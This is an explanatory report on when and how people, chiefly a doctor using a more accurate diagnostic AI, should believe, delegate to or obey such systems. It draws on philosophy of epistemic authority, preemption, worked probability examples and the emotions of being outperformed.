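# Human deference to more capable AI: knowledge, skill, pride and subordination

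## What it means to defer to a more capable machine

To defer to someone is to let their judgment settle a question you might have tried to settle yourself. Patients defer to doctors, clients to lawyers, passengers to pilots. Until recently, the better judge was nearly always another person, or an instrument like a thermometer that is useful for one narrow question. Some AI systems now judge better than trained professionals on matters those professionals consider central to their work.

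Several disciplines bear on this situation, including social epistemology (the study of how people get knowledge from one another), political philosophy, the philosophy of emotion and experimental psychology. Three questions recur in their work. When should a person defer to a machine that judges better than she does? How does deferring affect her, her skill and her sense of her own worth? And can she accept the lower position, and perhaps take instructions, without resentment? Answering one question need not settle the others. It might be right for a doctor to defer in every case even though she would lose a skill that took her ten years to acquire, and she might lose it without anyone having wronged her.

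### Believing, delegating, obeying

A realistic example is a hospital doctor who works with a diagnostic system that is more accurate than she is. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study of such a system in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the software coordinates a simulated panel of clinicians, selects questions about the patient's history, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports Microsoft's figures. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while general physicians did so 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency admissions the figures were 80% for the system and 47% for doctors.

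The comparison on the hard cases somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because in a real hospital those cases would go to specialists or a team, and 박 notes that the study's doctors were internists and generalists. A separate study of emergency diagnosis found a narrower gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. Still, a doctor who is less accurate than her software is no longer hypothetical.

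Suppose a patient comes in with fever and aching joints. The doctor suspects an infection, but the system's diagnosis is a rare inflammatory disease she has never seen. She can respond in three different ways, all of which people call deferring.

A doctor who believes a diagnosis because an AI system produced it is showing epistemic deference. A source is an epistemic authority for her if it is in a substantially better position than she is to reach the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the older term "theoretical authority" and gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to adopt a belief. Whether the diagnosis should also replace the reasons she already had, which philosophers call preemption, is a separate question. Believing the diagnosis also doesn't settle what she does next, since she may hold off treatment because the patient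 is frail or doesn't want it.

She can also let the system decide. Suppose she arranges for its output to go straight to the pharmacy without her review. She then needs no belief about this patient and may never learn the diagnosis. She might even glance at the file, think the system mistaken, and leave the order alone because she knows that her corrections do more harm than good on average. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine with no physician in the loop, an arrangement that physicians have warned could put patients at risk. Our doctor chose to hand the decision over and can take it back whenever she wants.

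Obedience is different again. Suppose the hospital requires her to follow the system's output. If she gives the drug because she is convinced that the diagnosis is right, she complies with the rule but doesn't obey it in the sense that interests political philosophers. Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a person obeys only when she does something because someone told her to. Practical authority is the standing to give such instructions. Most theorists add that the reason it gives her to act doesn't depend on what the instruction says. If the order had named a different drug, she would have had the same duty to follow it, within whatever limits the authority has. Here the hospital has the authority, and the machine supplies the content of the order.

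Even great accuracy need not give an adviser the right to issue orders, as a dispute between the philosophers Stephen Darwall and Joseph Raz shows. Raz proposed, roughly, that one person normally has authority over another if the second would do better, by the reasons that already apply to him, to follow the first person's directives than to work things out for himself. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) sets out Darwall's counterexample, in which a man wants to provide for his retirement and would do best to follow a financial expert's directives. The case seems to meet Raz's test, yet the expert has acquired no right to the man's obedience. If he ignores her, he is imprudent but has not violated any duty to her.

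Raz agreed that the financial expert has no practical authority, but he disagreed about why and denied that the case met his test at all. He replied that her authority is epistemic. Once the client believes her about which fund to choose, he knows as well as she does which one he should choose, and a command from her would add nothing. By contrast, a law about which side of the road to drive on creates the right answer, since drivers have none to learn until the legislator picks a side. McBride does not say which man is right, and for the doctor it hardly matters. Her diagnostic system is far more like the financial expert than the legislator. Its accuracy gives her a reason to believe its diagnoses, and perhaps to let it decide, but accuracy alone does not give it a right to command her on either man's account.

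Linda Zagzebski modelled her account of authority over belief on Raz's account of political authority. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, objects that she overlooks important differences between the two. For a doctor, the most important difference is that disbelieving a reliable system is probably a mistake, while disobeying a legitimate order is insubordination even if she turns out to be right. Studies of diagnostic accuracy provide direct evidence about whether she is making a mistake, but very little about insubordination or about what political philosophers call domination, which is being subject to another's unchecked power whether or not it is ever used.

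### Better at what, and for whom

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an authority only for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time and relative to a particular goal. In the hospital, the system may be an authority for our doctor but not for the rheumatologist upstairs. It may be better than she is at naming rare diseases but worse at noticing that the patient is lying about how much he drinks. It may have been useless three years ago. It may serve her well if she wants the right diagnosis but badly if she wants to understand the disease.

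Authority in this sense also differs from expertise. In the usage Lange adopts, an expert has to meet an absolute standard and know more about the subject than most people, while an authority only has to be far enough ahead of the person who relies on it. In Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012), an authority can be anything a conscientious person would let "stand in for" her in trying to get at the truth, including an object or even a strategy.

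Judgment about what to investigate next looks harder to hand over to a machine than diagnosis, which is at least a matter of matching findings to known diseases. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure this judgment. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a model on. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent builds and runs it on a single processor. The model then reads the report and designs the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of real time have passed.

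Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of them recently at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, who worked with the same coding agent and budget and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard. A model's multiplier measures its efficiency. If the expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach some score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

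The interval is wide, and its lower end is only a little better than parity. But the standard was the best of at least two specialists on each problem, so the ordinary expert is further behind than the headline figure suggests. More importantly, neither the humans nor the machines had to choose a problem worth solving, and the problems came with a quick, clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

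The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and later threw out any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the 540 machine submissions nor the human ones contained any component that was new to the literature.

A test with a similar name suggests the opposite. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. But the answer key consists of human opinion, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it differed from them. The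 test is therefore better evidence that models judge differently from experts than that they judge worse. Even so, a scientist who read both studies could reasonably let a model choose her next experiment but decide for herself what to work on for the next five years.

### Five emotions and what they are about

Everyday language lumps together several of the feelings a person is likely to have when she learns that a machine does her job better. Philosophers distinguish emotions by their objects (who or what they are about) and by what the person feeling them takes to be true.

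The envier suffers because a rival has a good that he lacks, such as a possession, a talent or a rank, and he regards this difference as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes a long debate over whether envy must include a wish that the rival lose the good, or whether there is a benign kind that only spurs the envier to catch up. Our doctor might envy a colleague with a sharper eye, but she could envy the diagnostic system only if she saw it as a rival.

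People often confuse jealousy with envy. Jealousy involves three parties, and the jealous person cares most about the one whose affection she is losing or fears losing, rather than about the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests telling jealousy and envy apart by asking who could be replaced without changing the feeling. A doctor who is jealous because her patients now confide in an app would mind just as much if they confided in the doctor next door, while a doctor who envies her colleague's fame would mind much less if it had gone to a stranger in another field.

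Resentment requires a moral complaint, a belief that someone has wronged or slighted you and should answer for it. A doctor who loses the final say over her patients because an administrator never thought to consult her may well have been wronged, and she would then resent the administrator. Being less accurate than a machine does not in itself wrong her. In practice, resentment can be hard to tell from envy, because envious people tend to find some injustice to complain about, and the complaint may be a rationalisation of the envy. This may also be true of workers who call a new system unfair.

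Shame and pride are about oneself. People feel ashamed when they see themselves as falling short of a standard they accept, or as exposed to others in that condition. Shame requires neither a rival nor a wrongdoer. The doctor may feel it when the system catches a disease that she thinks any competent physician would have caught. Pride is pleasure in something good that one counts as one's own. A doctor who merely passes on the system's diagnosis has trouble counting it as hers. If she makes her own diagnoses, but less well than the system does, she may start to wonder how good they are.

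Emotions involve taking something to be true, so they can be mistaken. Fear is fitting only when the thing feared is dangerous, and these five emotions can be fitting or unfitting in the same way. Whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it does the person any good, reflects well on her, or is common. If a survey found that nine in ten doctors resent their diagnostic software, that would not show that anyone had wronged them. Those doctors might also go on resenting it after hearing a sound argument that nobody had.

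## When a better judge's verdict should replace your own reasons

Suppose the doctor accepts that her diagnostic system is better than she is at telling infections from inflammatory diseases. She has examined the patient and has reasons to suspect an infection, but the system gives a different diagnosis. Some philosophers think she should stop using her own reasons. Others think she should weigh them against the system's diagnosis, even if the diagnosis usually outweighs them. For now, it doesn't matter whether software can be an authority in every sense philosophers care about, as long as the system is right more often than she is.

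### From directives to beliefs

Joseph Raz's account of authority started with action. Under his normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if the other would do better by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. Raz also held that an authority's directive preempts the subject's other reasons. A sailor who weighs the captain's order against other considerations, and disobeys if they outweigh it, is treating the order as advice.

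Linda Zagzebski extended both ideas to belief. On her account, another person's authority over what I believe is justified if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by working the question out myself. Their belief then replaces my other reasons, and if they had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe that. In *Epistemic Authority* Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. Preemption seems right for a thermometer, since few people average its reading with their own sense of how warm it is.

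Raz argues that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, rather than just be given a lot of weight. In his example, you are deciding whether to sell some shares, and all you know about a certain financial expert is that she makes the right choice more often than you do. You could ignore her, follow her every time, or give her opinion extra weight but sometimes go with your own judgment. If you take the third option, you will do as well as she does when you agree with her and worse when you don't. You can match her record only by following her every time. Zagzebski applies the same reasoning, now known as the track-record argument, to beliefs.

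### Ninety per cent against seventy

A numerical example shows how much this argument proves. Suppose that half of a group of patients with fever and swollen joints have an infection and the other half have an inflammatory disease. The system diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients correctly, and the doctor, on her own, diagnoses 70 correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is just as likely to be wrong about a patient the system gets wrong as about any other. Then, for every 100 patients, both are right in 63 cases and both are wrong in 3. Only the system is right in 27, and only the doctor is right in 7.

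So the doctor and the system disagree about 34 patients, and the system is right about 27 of those, or 79%. They agree about the other 66, and are right about 63 of them, or 95%. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right about 90 patients. If she sticks to her own diagnosis in half of the disagreements, and her stubbornness is unrelated to whether she is right, she will be right about 80. Her own diagnosis is wrong for only 30% of patients overall, but for 79% of those on whom she and the system disagree.

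This is a good argument for following the system, but not yet for replacing your reasons instead of weighing them. A doctor who weighs correctly starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the system is right. Her own contrary opinion is worth 7 to 3, which lowers the odds to 27 to 7, still in the system's favour. She therefore follows the system in every disagreement, as does a colleague who never consults his own opinion. The track-record argument counts only against people who give their own judgment too much weight.

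The two doctors will differ in how confident they are. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that preemption goes especially wrong when a person and an authority already share a belief. In our example, a doctor who replaces her reasons with the system's verdict will be 90% confident whatever she thought beforehand, but she should be 95% confident if she had reached the same diagnosis and 79% if she hadn't. Suppose the treatment for inflammatory disease is a steroid that could badly harm a patient with an infection, so she should prescribe it only if she is at least 85% sure. When the system diagnoses inflammatory disease, she should prescribe the steroid if she had reached the same diagnosis and order more tests if she had suspected an infection, but a doctor who preempts will prescribe it in both cases.

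One doctor's disagreement is not enough to overturn the system's diagnosis, but disagreement from several doctors can be. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and all reject the diagnosis, they are right about 59% of the time.

| Doctors consulted | How often the system is right |
|---|---|
| One, who agrees | 95% |
| One, who disagrees | 79% |
| Two, who both disagree | 62% |
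| Three, who all disagree | 41% |

Real doctors often learned from the same teachers and textbooks, so their errors are not independent. If the three always make the same mistakes, their unanimous verdict counts as one opinion, and the system is still right 79% of the time when they disagree with it. The doctor may also share errors with the system. At one extreme, she is wrong about all 10 patients that the system gets wrong, and about 20 more. They then disagree only about those 20, and the system is right about all of them. When they agree, the system is right about 70 patients out of 80, or 87.5%, so her agreement makes it slightly less likely to be right than its usual 90%. At the other extreme, they are never wrong about the same patient, and the system is right in 30 of their 40 disagreements. A single doctor who treats all disagreements alike should therefore follow the system however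 their errors overlap.

### When overriding pays

She could still do better than the system if she could identify the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting the system's answer means accepting the other one. So overriding it improves her accuracy only in cases where the system is right less than half the time, given everything she knows, including the fact that she disagrees with it. This can happen even with kinds of cases the system usually gets right. If it is right for 60% of patients of some kind, she is right for 70%, and their errors are independent, it is right in only 39% of their disagreements about those patients.

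Her own sense of certainty might also help her decide when to override the system. Suppose she feels very sure about one patient in four and is right about 97% of those, but only 61% of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 70%. If the system is right 90% of the time in both groups, overriding it only when she feels very sure would make her right nearly 92% of the time, compared with 90% if she always deferred. This small gain is easy to lose. If she is right about only 88% of the patients she feels very sure about, any policy of overriding based on her certainty would be less accurate than always deferring. She would need good records to know how reliable her certainty is.

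A defender of preemption can answer that the system was never an authority for the doctor on the patients she is so good at diagnosing. This is consistent, because authority is relative to a domain. But it makes the theory harder to use, because she now has to use her own judgment to decide whether the theory allows her to rely on that judgment.

Suppose she thinks a recent update may have broken the system, making its answers no better than coin flips. If she puts the chance of this at one half, she should expect the system to be right 70% of the time, the same as her own record. So she should keep following it as long as she thinks it probably still works.

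Keren makes a different objection to the track-record argument, which is that a person can suspend judgment, believing neither a claim nor its opposite. The shares example has no such third option, because someone who can't decide whether to sell ends up in the same position as someone who decides not to. If the doctor suspends judgment whenever she and the system disagree, she will be wrong about 3 patients in 100, compared with the system's 10. But she will have no opinion about 34 patients, 27 of whom the system diagnosed correctly. Suspending judgment is therefore better than deferring only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good, which may well be the case when a dangerous steroid is involved.

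Keren also argues that you shouldn't believe someone just because they are more reliable than you. Suppose Ignorant Al knows that he is very likely to get a question wrong, and that Sue, a sophomore, is slightly less likely to. Copying Sue is the best he can do, but if someone asks how he knows the answer, he can't reply that his other methods are even worse. Action is different because when you have to do something, the best available option is justified even if it is poor. A system that picks the right disease 15% of the time is better than a doctor who does so 10% of the time, but nobody should believe its diagnoses.

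Even so, Keren accepts preemption, basing it on the nature of trust. Trusting a babysitter requires seeing her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras throughout the house, and trusting a thinker requires seeing a reason not to weigh all the evidence yourself as a precaution. In his view, an authority passes on her own good reasons for the belief. If she has none, her word gives you only a misleading reason. The doctor therefore needs more on Keren's view than on Zagzebski's. She needs grounds for thinking that the system's diagnosis has good support, as well as for thinking that it is more likely to be right than hers.

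### Evidence the expert has already used

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann make what is probably the best argument for preemption, in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gets a reason to think that the belief came from a better evaluation of her own evidence. That reason undercuts her evidence rather than outweighing it. If you see some widgets that look red, and a colleague tells you that they are under a red light, their looking red becomes worthless as evidence, even though he hasn't given you any evidence that they aren't red.

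Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that he was wrong. But Einstein had everyday experiences too, and presumably took them into account. If Sara combines her own experience with his verdict, she may count the same evidence twice or weigh it badly, and she will depart at least slightly from an opinion she knows is better than her own. Any such departure is probably irrational.

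Grundmann attaches three conditions. Sara must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that his judgment rests on considerations outside physics, or that more than one response to the evidence would be rational. She also sets aside only her reasons about physics. If she has heard that her teacher makes up quotations, she can still treat that as a reason for doubt.

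Much of the dispute about weighing is over whether these conditions hold. The earlier sums depend on the doctor bringing something of her own to the diagnosis. If the system has already used all her findings and interpreted them at least as well as she could, her agreement may add nothing, leaving the figure at 90%. She has typed in the fever and the blood counts, so she shouldn't count them again, but she may have left out that the patient hesitated when she asked about his drinking. She may still have something to contribute when both have used the same evidence, since a second person who adds up the same column of figures may catch a mistake.

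The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects with the case of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. If the physician's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons, he seems to have no grounds for rejecting the advice. Zagzebski replied that an outrageous belief can lead us to stop regarding someone as an authority. Grundmann thinks she can't make this reply, because a preempted reason has no weight and so can't be used to reject the authority. He allows the patient to appeal only to reasons from outside medicine. If the prescription were for 40,000 pills, for instance, the patient could object that nobody can swallow that many.

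Grundmann accepts that laypeople will then have to believe some things that strike them as outrageous, but he points out that such claims can still be true. If you add 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, the gap between the rope and the ground will be 1.9 metres all the way round, though most people expect it to be close to zero.

Still, the comparison with red light seems strained. Under a red light white widgets look red as well, so their looking red is no evidence of their colour. A doctor's impression that a dose is absurd is evidence against it, because she rarely has that impression of doses that are fine. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is garbled, and that half of the garbled outputs look absurd to her, while only one sound output in 100,000 does. Then an output that looks absurd to her has a 98% chance of being garbled. She can work this out without thinking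 that she is better at medicine than the system. The figures would be very different in geometry, where, as the rope example shows, an untrained person's sense of the absurd is not very reliable.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey adds an objection to both the original and revised versions of preemption. A predatory expert may want his victim to set aside the very reasons that would have warned her. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* offers a partial defence, narrowing the thesis so that people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. Grundmann's version doesn't require a patient to set aside evidence that her doctor is dishonest, because that isn't evidence about medicine. This helps a patient who has caught her doctor lying, but it does much less for one whose only sign of trouble is that the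 treatment itself seems wrong. The same would be true for a hospital whose diagnostic software came from a company that also sells the drugs.

Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and others have also objected that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. Suppose the doctor had good reasons to diagnose an infection, and the system gives the same diagnosis. Preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on those reasons. If the manufacturer recalls the system the following week, what is her diagnosis based on? Grundmann would have to answer that preempted reasons are unusable only while the system counts as an authority, so she could now use them again. That answer is reasonable, provided she formed her own reasons in the first place and still remembers them.

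### Lange's four conditions

Lange believes that AI makes these problems worse. Someone who knows a system has an excellent record may wrongly assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. Human experts often show signs that they are wrong, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves, but many AI systems show no comparable signs. And if a system outputs a diagnosis without any grounds for it, a doctor who gives up her own reasons has none left. This last complaint applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a language model, which will produce an explanation on request, although the explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

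Lange therefore rejects preemption for AI in favour of a total evidence view, on which the system's output is a strong reason that contributes to the user's judgment without replacing her other reasons. In its precise form, the view tells her to withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which testing has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
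3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

Lange's view clearly differs from Zagzebski's original version of preemption, but it is hard to distinguish from Grundmann's. Grundmann also exempts questions outside the expert's field and evidence the expert hasn't considered, and he would treat signs of bias as reasons to doubt that the source is an expert at all. When none of Lange's four conditions holds, the user defers, and the reasons the system has already considered make no difference to what she ends up believing, which is roughly what preemption was supposed to mean. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some qualified forms of preemption can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Lange can explain this, but only when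 one of the four conditions holds.

The practical difference is what the user does before she defers. A doctor who lets the system's verdict replace her own reasons could skip the examination and read the output. On Lange's view, the doctor has to keep forming her own opinions, or she won't notice when the system has left something out. Lange hopes that this will also preserve the doctor's expertise. But it takes time, and a hospital that bought the system to save time may not want to pay for it.

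The conditions don't always give the right answer, as the worked example shows. Three doctors who are each right 70% of the time are not comparably reliable to a system that is right 90% of the time, so on a literal reading their unanimous dissent gives no reason to withhold deference, even though the system is probably wrong. Lange could fix this by treating the panel as a single authority, since a unanimous verdict from three such doctors is right 93% of the time. The condition about new evidence can have the opposite fault, giving a reason to withhold deference when the system is probably right. Suppose the patient mentions a trip to a region where infections are common, and nobody has told the system. When the doctor and the system disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 in the system's favour, so to make them even, the trip would have to be nearly four times as likely if she is right as if the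 system is. A single trip is rarely such strong evidence. She would do better to enter it and run the system again, as Lange suggests. The four conditions are good reasons to take a second look, but whom to believe after that depends on the odds.

Lange also thinks that few current systems deserve deference by this standard, because a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect that one of the conditions applies. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest.

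### Letting the expert decide

Many systems output probabilities, and philosophers have looked for an exact rule for responding to them. The simplest rule is to match them, so if the forecaster's probability of rain is 70%, yours should be 70% too. Principles of this kind are called Reflection principles. They are in effect preemption for probabilities, because the forecaster's probability replaces whatever you thought beforehand.

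*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why matching fails when an expert isn't sure that she deserves deference. Suppose you want to defer to the best diagnostician in the country, whoever that is, and she is only 70% confident that she is the best. Reflection requires you to adopt all her opinions on the supposition that she is the best, including her 70% confidence that she is. But on that supposition you are certain that she is the best, so you can't also be 70% confident of it.

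A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she learned what the expert's opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true, and you think them equally likely. The expert gives whichever is true a probability of 20%. She always leans towards the falsehood, so anyone who let her choose his bets would lose every time. But if she learned what the expert's opinions were, she could work out which possibility was true. Your opinions can therefore satisfy the repaired principle even though you know that she is always misleading.

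On their own proposal, you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would be at least as willing to have it made using her probabilities as using your own. They call this principle Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. Suppose again that you are evenly divided between A and B, but that the expert will be 90% confident of A if A is true and 80% confident of B if B is true. You would happily let her choose all your bets, but you wouldn't match her confidence, because learning that she was 90% confident of A would make you certain of it.

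Value is about choices, so Dorst and colleagues look for an equivalent rule about opinions. They find Total Trust, which applies to estimates of any quantity, such as next week's rainfall or the payoff from a bet. You satisfy it if, on learning that the expert's estimate was at least a given figure, your own estimate would be at least that figure too. They prove that you satisfy Total Trust exactly when you satisfy Value.

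You can trust the expert in this way on every yes-or-no question and still not want her to choose for you. Their counterexample has three possibilities, and you trust the expert on every claim about them. A bet wins 29 in one possibility, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in the third. She would take the bet, because it has an expected gain of at least 0.3 on any opinion she might hold. But by your own probabilities, it has an expected loss of 0.26.

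They also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. If you expect her to do better only on the widely used Brier score, which measures the squared distance between probabilities and the truth, you may still have good reason to make some decisions yourself. A better score on a single benchmark may therefore not be enough reason to hand over your decisions.

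Dorst and colleagues mostly discuss experts whom you trust about everything, but they point out that you may trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain and not about whether to throw out your old bananas. With this limited kind of trust, matching the expert's probability can be wrong even if she has no doubts about herself. One of their models can be adapted to weather. On a quarter of days the forecaster's probability of rain is 100%, and it rains. On another quarter it is zero, and it stays dry. On the rest it is 60%, but it rains on only half of them. You shouldn't match her 60%, but you should still prefer her judgment to your own if all you know is that it rains on half of all days. Consider a bet that wins $45 if it rains and loses $55 if it doesn't. On your own you would decline it. The forecaster would take it on three days out of four and make you an average of $8.75 a day.

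You would do better still by hearing her forecast first and correcting the 60% to 50%. You would then take the bet only on the days when she is certain, and average $11.25. Value only compares letting the expert decide with deciding without her. It doesn't settle whether you should hear her forecast and then decide for yourself, as defenders of total evidence recommend.

Our doctor does not trust her system in this strong sense. Suppose it gives every diagnosis it makes a probability of 90%. She has examined a patient and put the chance of inflammatory disease at 30%. If the system diagnoses inflammatory disease, she should raise her estimate to 79%, which is still short of the system's 90%. The gap is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for the steroid, which she should prescribe only above 85%. For patients like this one, she would do better never to prescribe it than to let the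 system decide. She can close the gap by entering her own findings, so that the system's probability takes them into account, or by learning from its record how far to discount its confidence when she disagrees.

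## Whether an AI system can be an authority, on facts and on morals

So far, this report has treated the doctor's system as an authority simply because it is right more often than she is. On traditional accounts, an authority must also know or understand much more about a subject than the person relying on it, and must pass this knowledge on through testimony. Most philosophers think testimony requires an intention to communicate. If current AI systems have no beliefs or intentions, as many philosophers presume, then none of them is an authority in this sense, however accurate it is.

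### Function, understanding or accountability

The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks we should change the definition of an authority so that it no longer requires beliefs. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) explains that Hauswald starts from the similarities between a novice's relationship with a human expert and a user's relationship with a language model. Someone struck by those similarities could instead deny that the model is an authority, or credit it with beliefs. On Hauswald's account, you defer to something when you take a fact about it, such as the diagnosis on the screen, as a sign that a claim is true, and the sign is strong enough that you should believe the claim. The sign has to be reliable, but it doesn't have to come from something with a mind. Lange agrees, and argues that if AI systems already serve as authorities, that is a reason to reject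 definitions that exclude them.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. The rings of a tree are a reliable sign of its age, so the definition would make them an authority on it. Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. Hauswald could probably add a condition that excludes tree rings without requiring an authority to have beliefs. The rings indicate only the tree's own age, whereas the diagnostic system answers thousands of questions about other things and changes its answers when the doctor enters new findings.

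*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that no amount of predictive accuracy makes a system an expert. The paper relies on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and character. On this view, an expert has to understand her subject and exercise intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. But the paper also argues that a person who successfully makes a system her own can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to rely on a superior judge would then be a duty to rely on the hybrid.

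This fits a radiologist who has learned her software's habits better than it fits our doctor. If our doctor often sticks to her own diagnosis when it differs from the software's, the partnership will probably be less accurate than the software alone. Patients would then be better off with just the software, even though the partnership understands more medicine. Ferrario and his co-authors could reply that such a doctor has not successfully made the system her own. But then making it her own would largely mean learning not to override it.

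One of Mizrahi's two arguments against treating language models as authorities is that they are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that if a model's output is bullshit, it doesn't deserve the respect we give to an authority. Hauswald's response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*. It's a fair question, because a thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, and we can measure how often it is wrong. A person who doesn't care about the truth will usually say false things sooner or later, but that is because he has other aims that a falsehood would serve.

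Mizrahi also argues that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says, and language models can't. Similarly, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the problem extends to research. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. The standard view is that this requires trust, which is possible only between agents who can be held to account, but opaque AI systems now do some of that work.

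If everyone agrees on how accurate the system is and how far its errors overlap with the doctor's, this dispute doesn't affect what she should believe about a patient. It does affect what happens after a mistake. A patient harmed by a careless colleague can demand an explanation and sue. If the doctor blames the software and the manufacturer blames the doctor, the patient may get neither an explanation nor compensation. But somebody can be accountable for a system's output even if the system itself isn't. A hospital could accept liability for every diagnosis its software makes, which would seem to satisfy Sparrow and his colleagues.

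Understanding matters most for patients unlike any the system has seen. A track record shows how well a source did on past cases, but a physician who understands why a drug works can sometimes see that it would be dangerous for someone with a condition that no trial included. So even a person who cares only about accuracy has a reason to ask whether the system understands anything, since the answer bears on whether it will stay accurate on new kinds of cases. She could also check this more directly by testing the system on unusual cases. If she wants to learn medicine herself, she needs a source that can explain its answers, and an accurate source may not be able to.

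Bell's main complaint about the debate is that redefining authority doesn't help anyone decide which AI system to believe. He would rather treat a system like a human witness by default, then check whether the differences between the two matter to the question at hand.

### Recognising a better judge

Someone who knows less than a source has to decide whether to believe it, but her ignorance seems to leave her unqualified to judge. Philosophers have long discussed this problem for a layperson faced with two rival experts. Hauswald calls the version with two AI systems the subject/2-AI problem. Bell thinks people can judge AI systems mostly as they judge human experts, by checking their track records, whether other authorities agree with them, and whether they show signs of bias. An AI system might be biased, for example, because its developers wrongly left some data out of its training.

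You don't need to be good at diagnosis to track how often a source is right, as long as you later learn the correct diagnosis. A biopsy or the course of the disease will often reveal it. But a short record can mislead. A source that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten cases right, so ten cases are not enough to distinguish it from one that is right 90% of the time. With fifty cases, its chance of scoring at least 90% falls below 0.1%. A doctor comparing her accuracy with an AI system's can save work by ordering biopsies only for patients on whom they disagree, because the other cases can't show which of them is better.

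Agreement between two sources can be evidence that they are right, even if the correct answer never becomes known. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and a question has one right answer and ten equally tempting wrong ones. Both sources will be right 49% of the time, but they will give the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time. So when they agree, they are right in about 98% of cases.

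With three sources, an outsider who knows nothing about the subject can even work out how accurate each one is. If sources A, B and C answer two-choice questions correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, A and B will agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The outsider sees only these three figures. For each pair, she doubles the rate of agreement and subtracts one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a source's score is defined as twice its accuracy minus one, each of these numbers is the product of the pair's two scores. Multiplying the two numbers that involve A and dividing by the third therefore gives the square of A's score, 0.64. Assuming the sources do better than chance, A's score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

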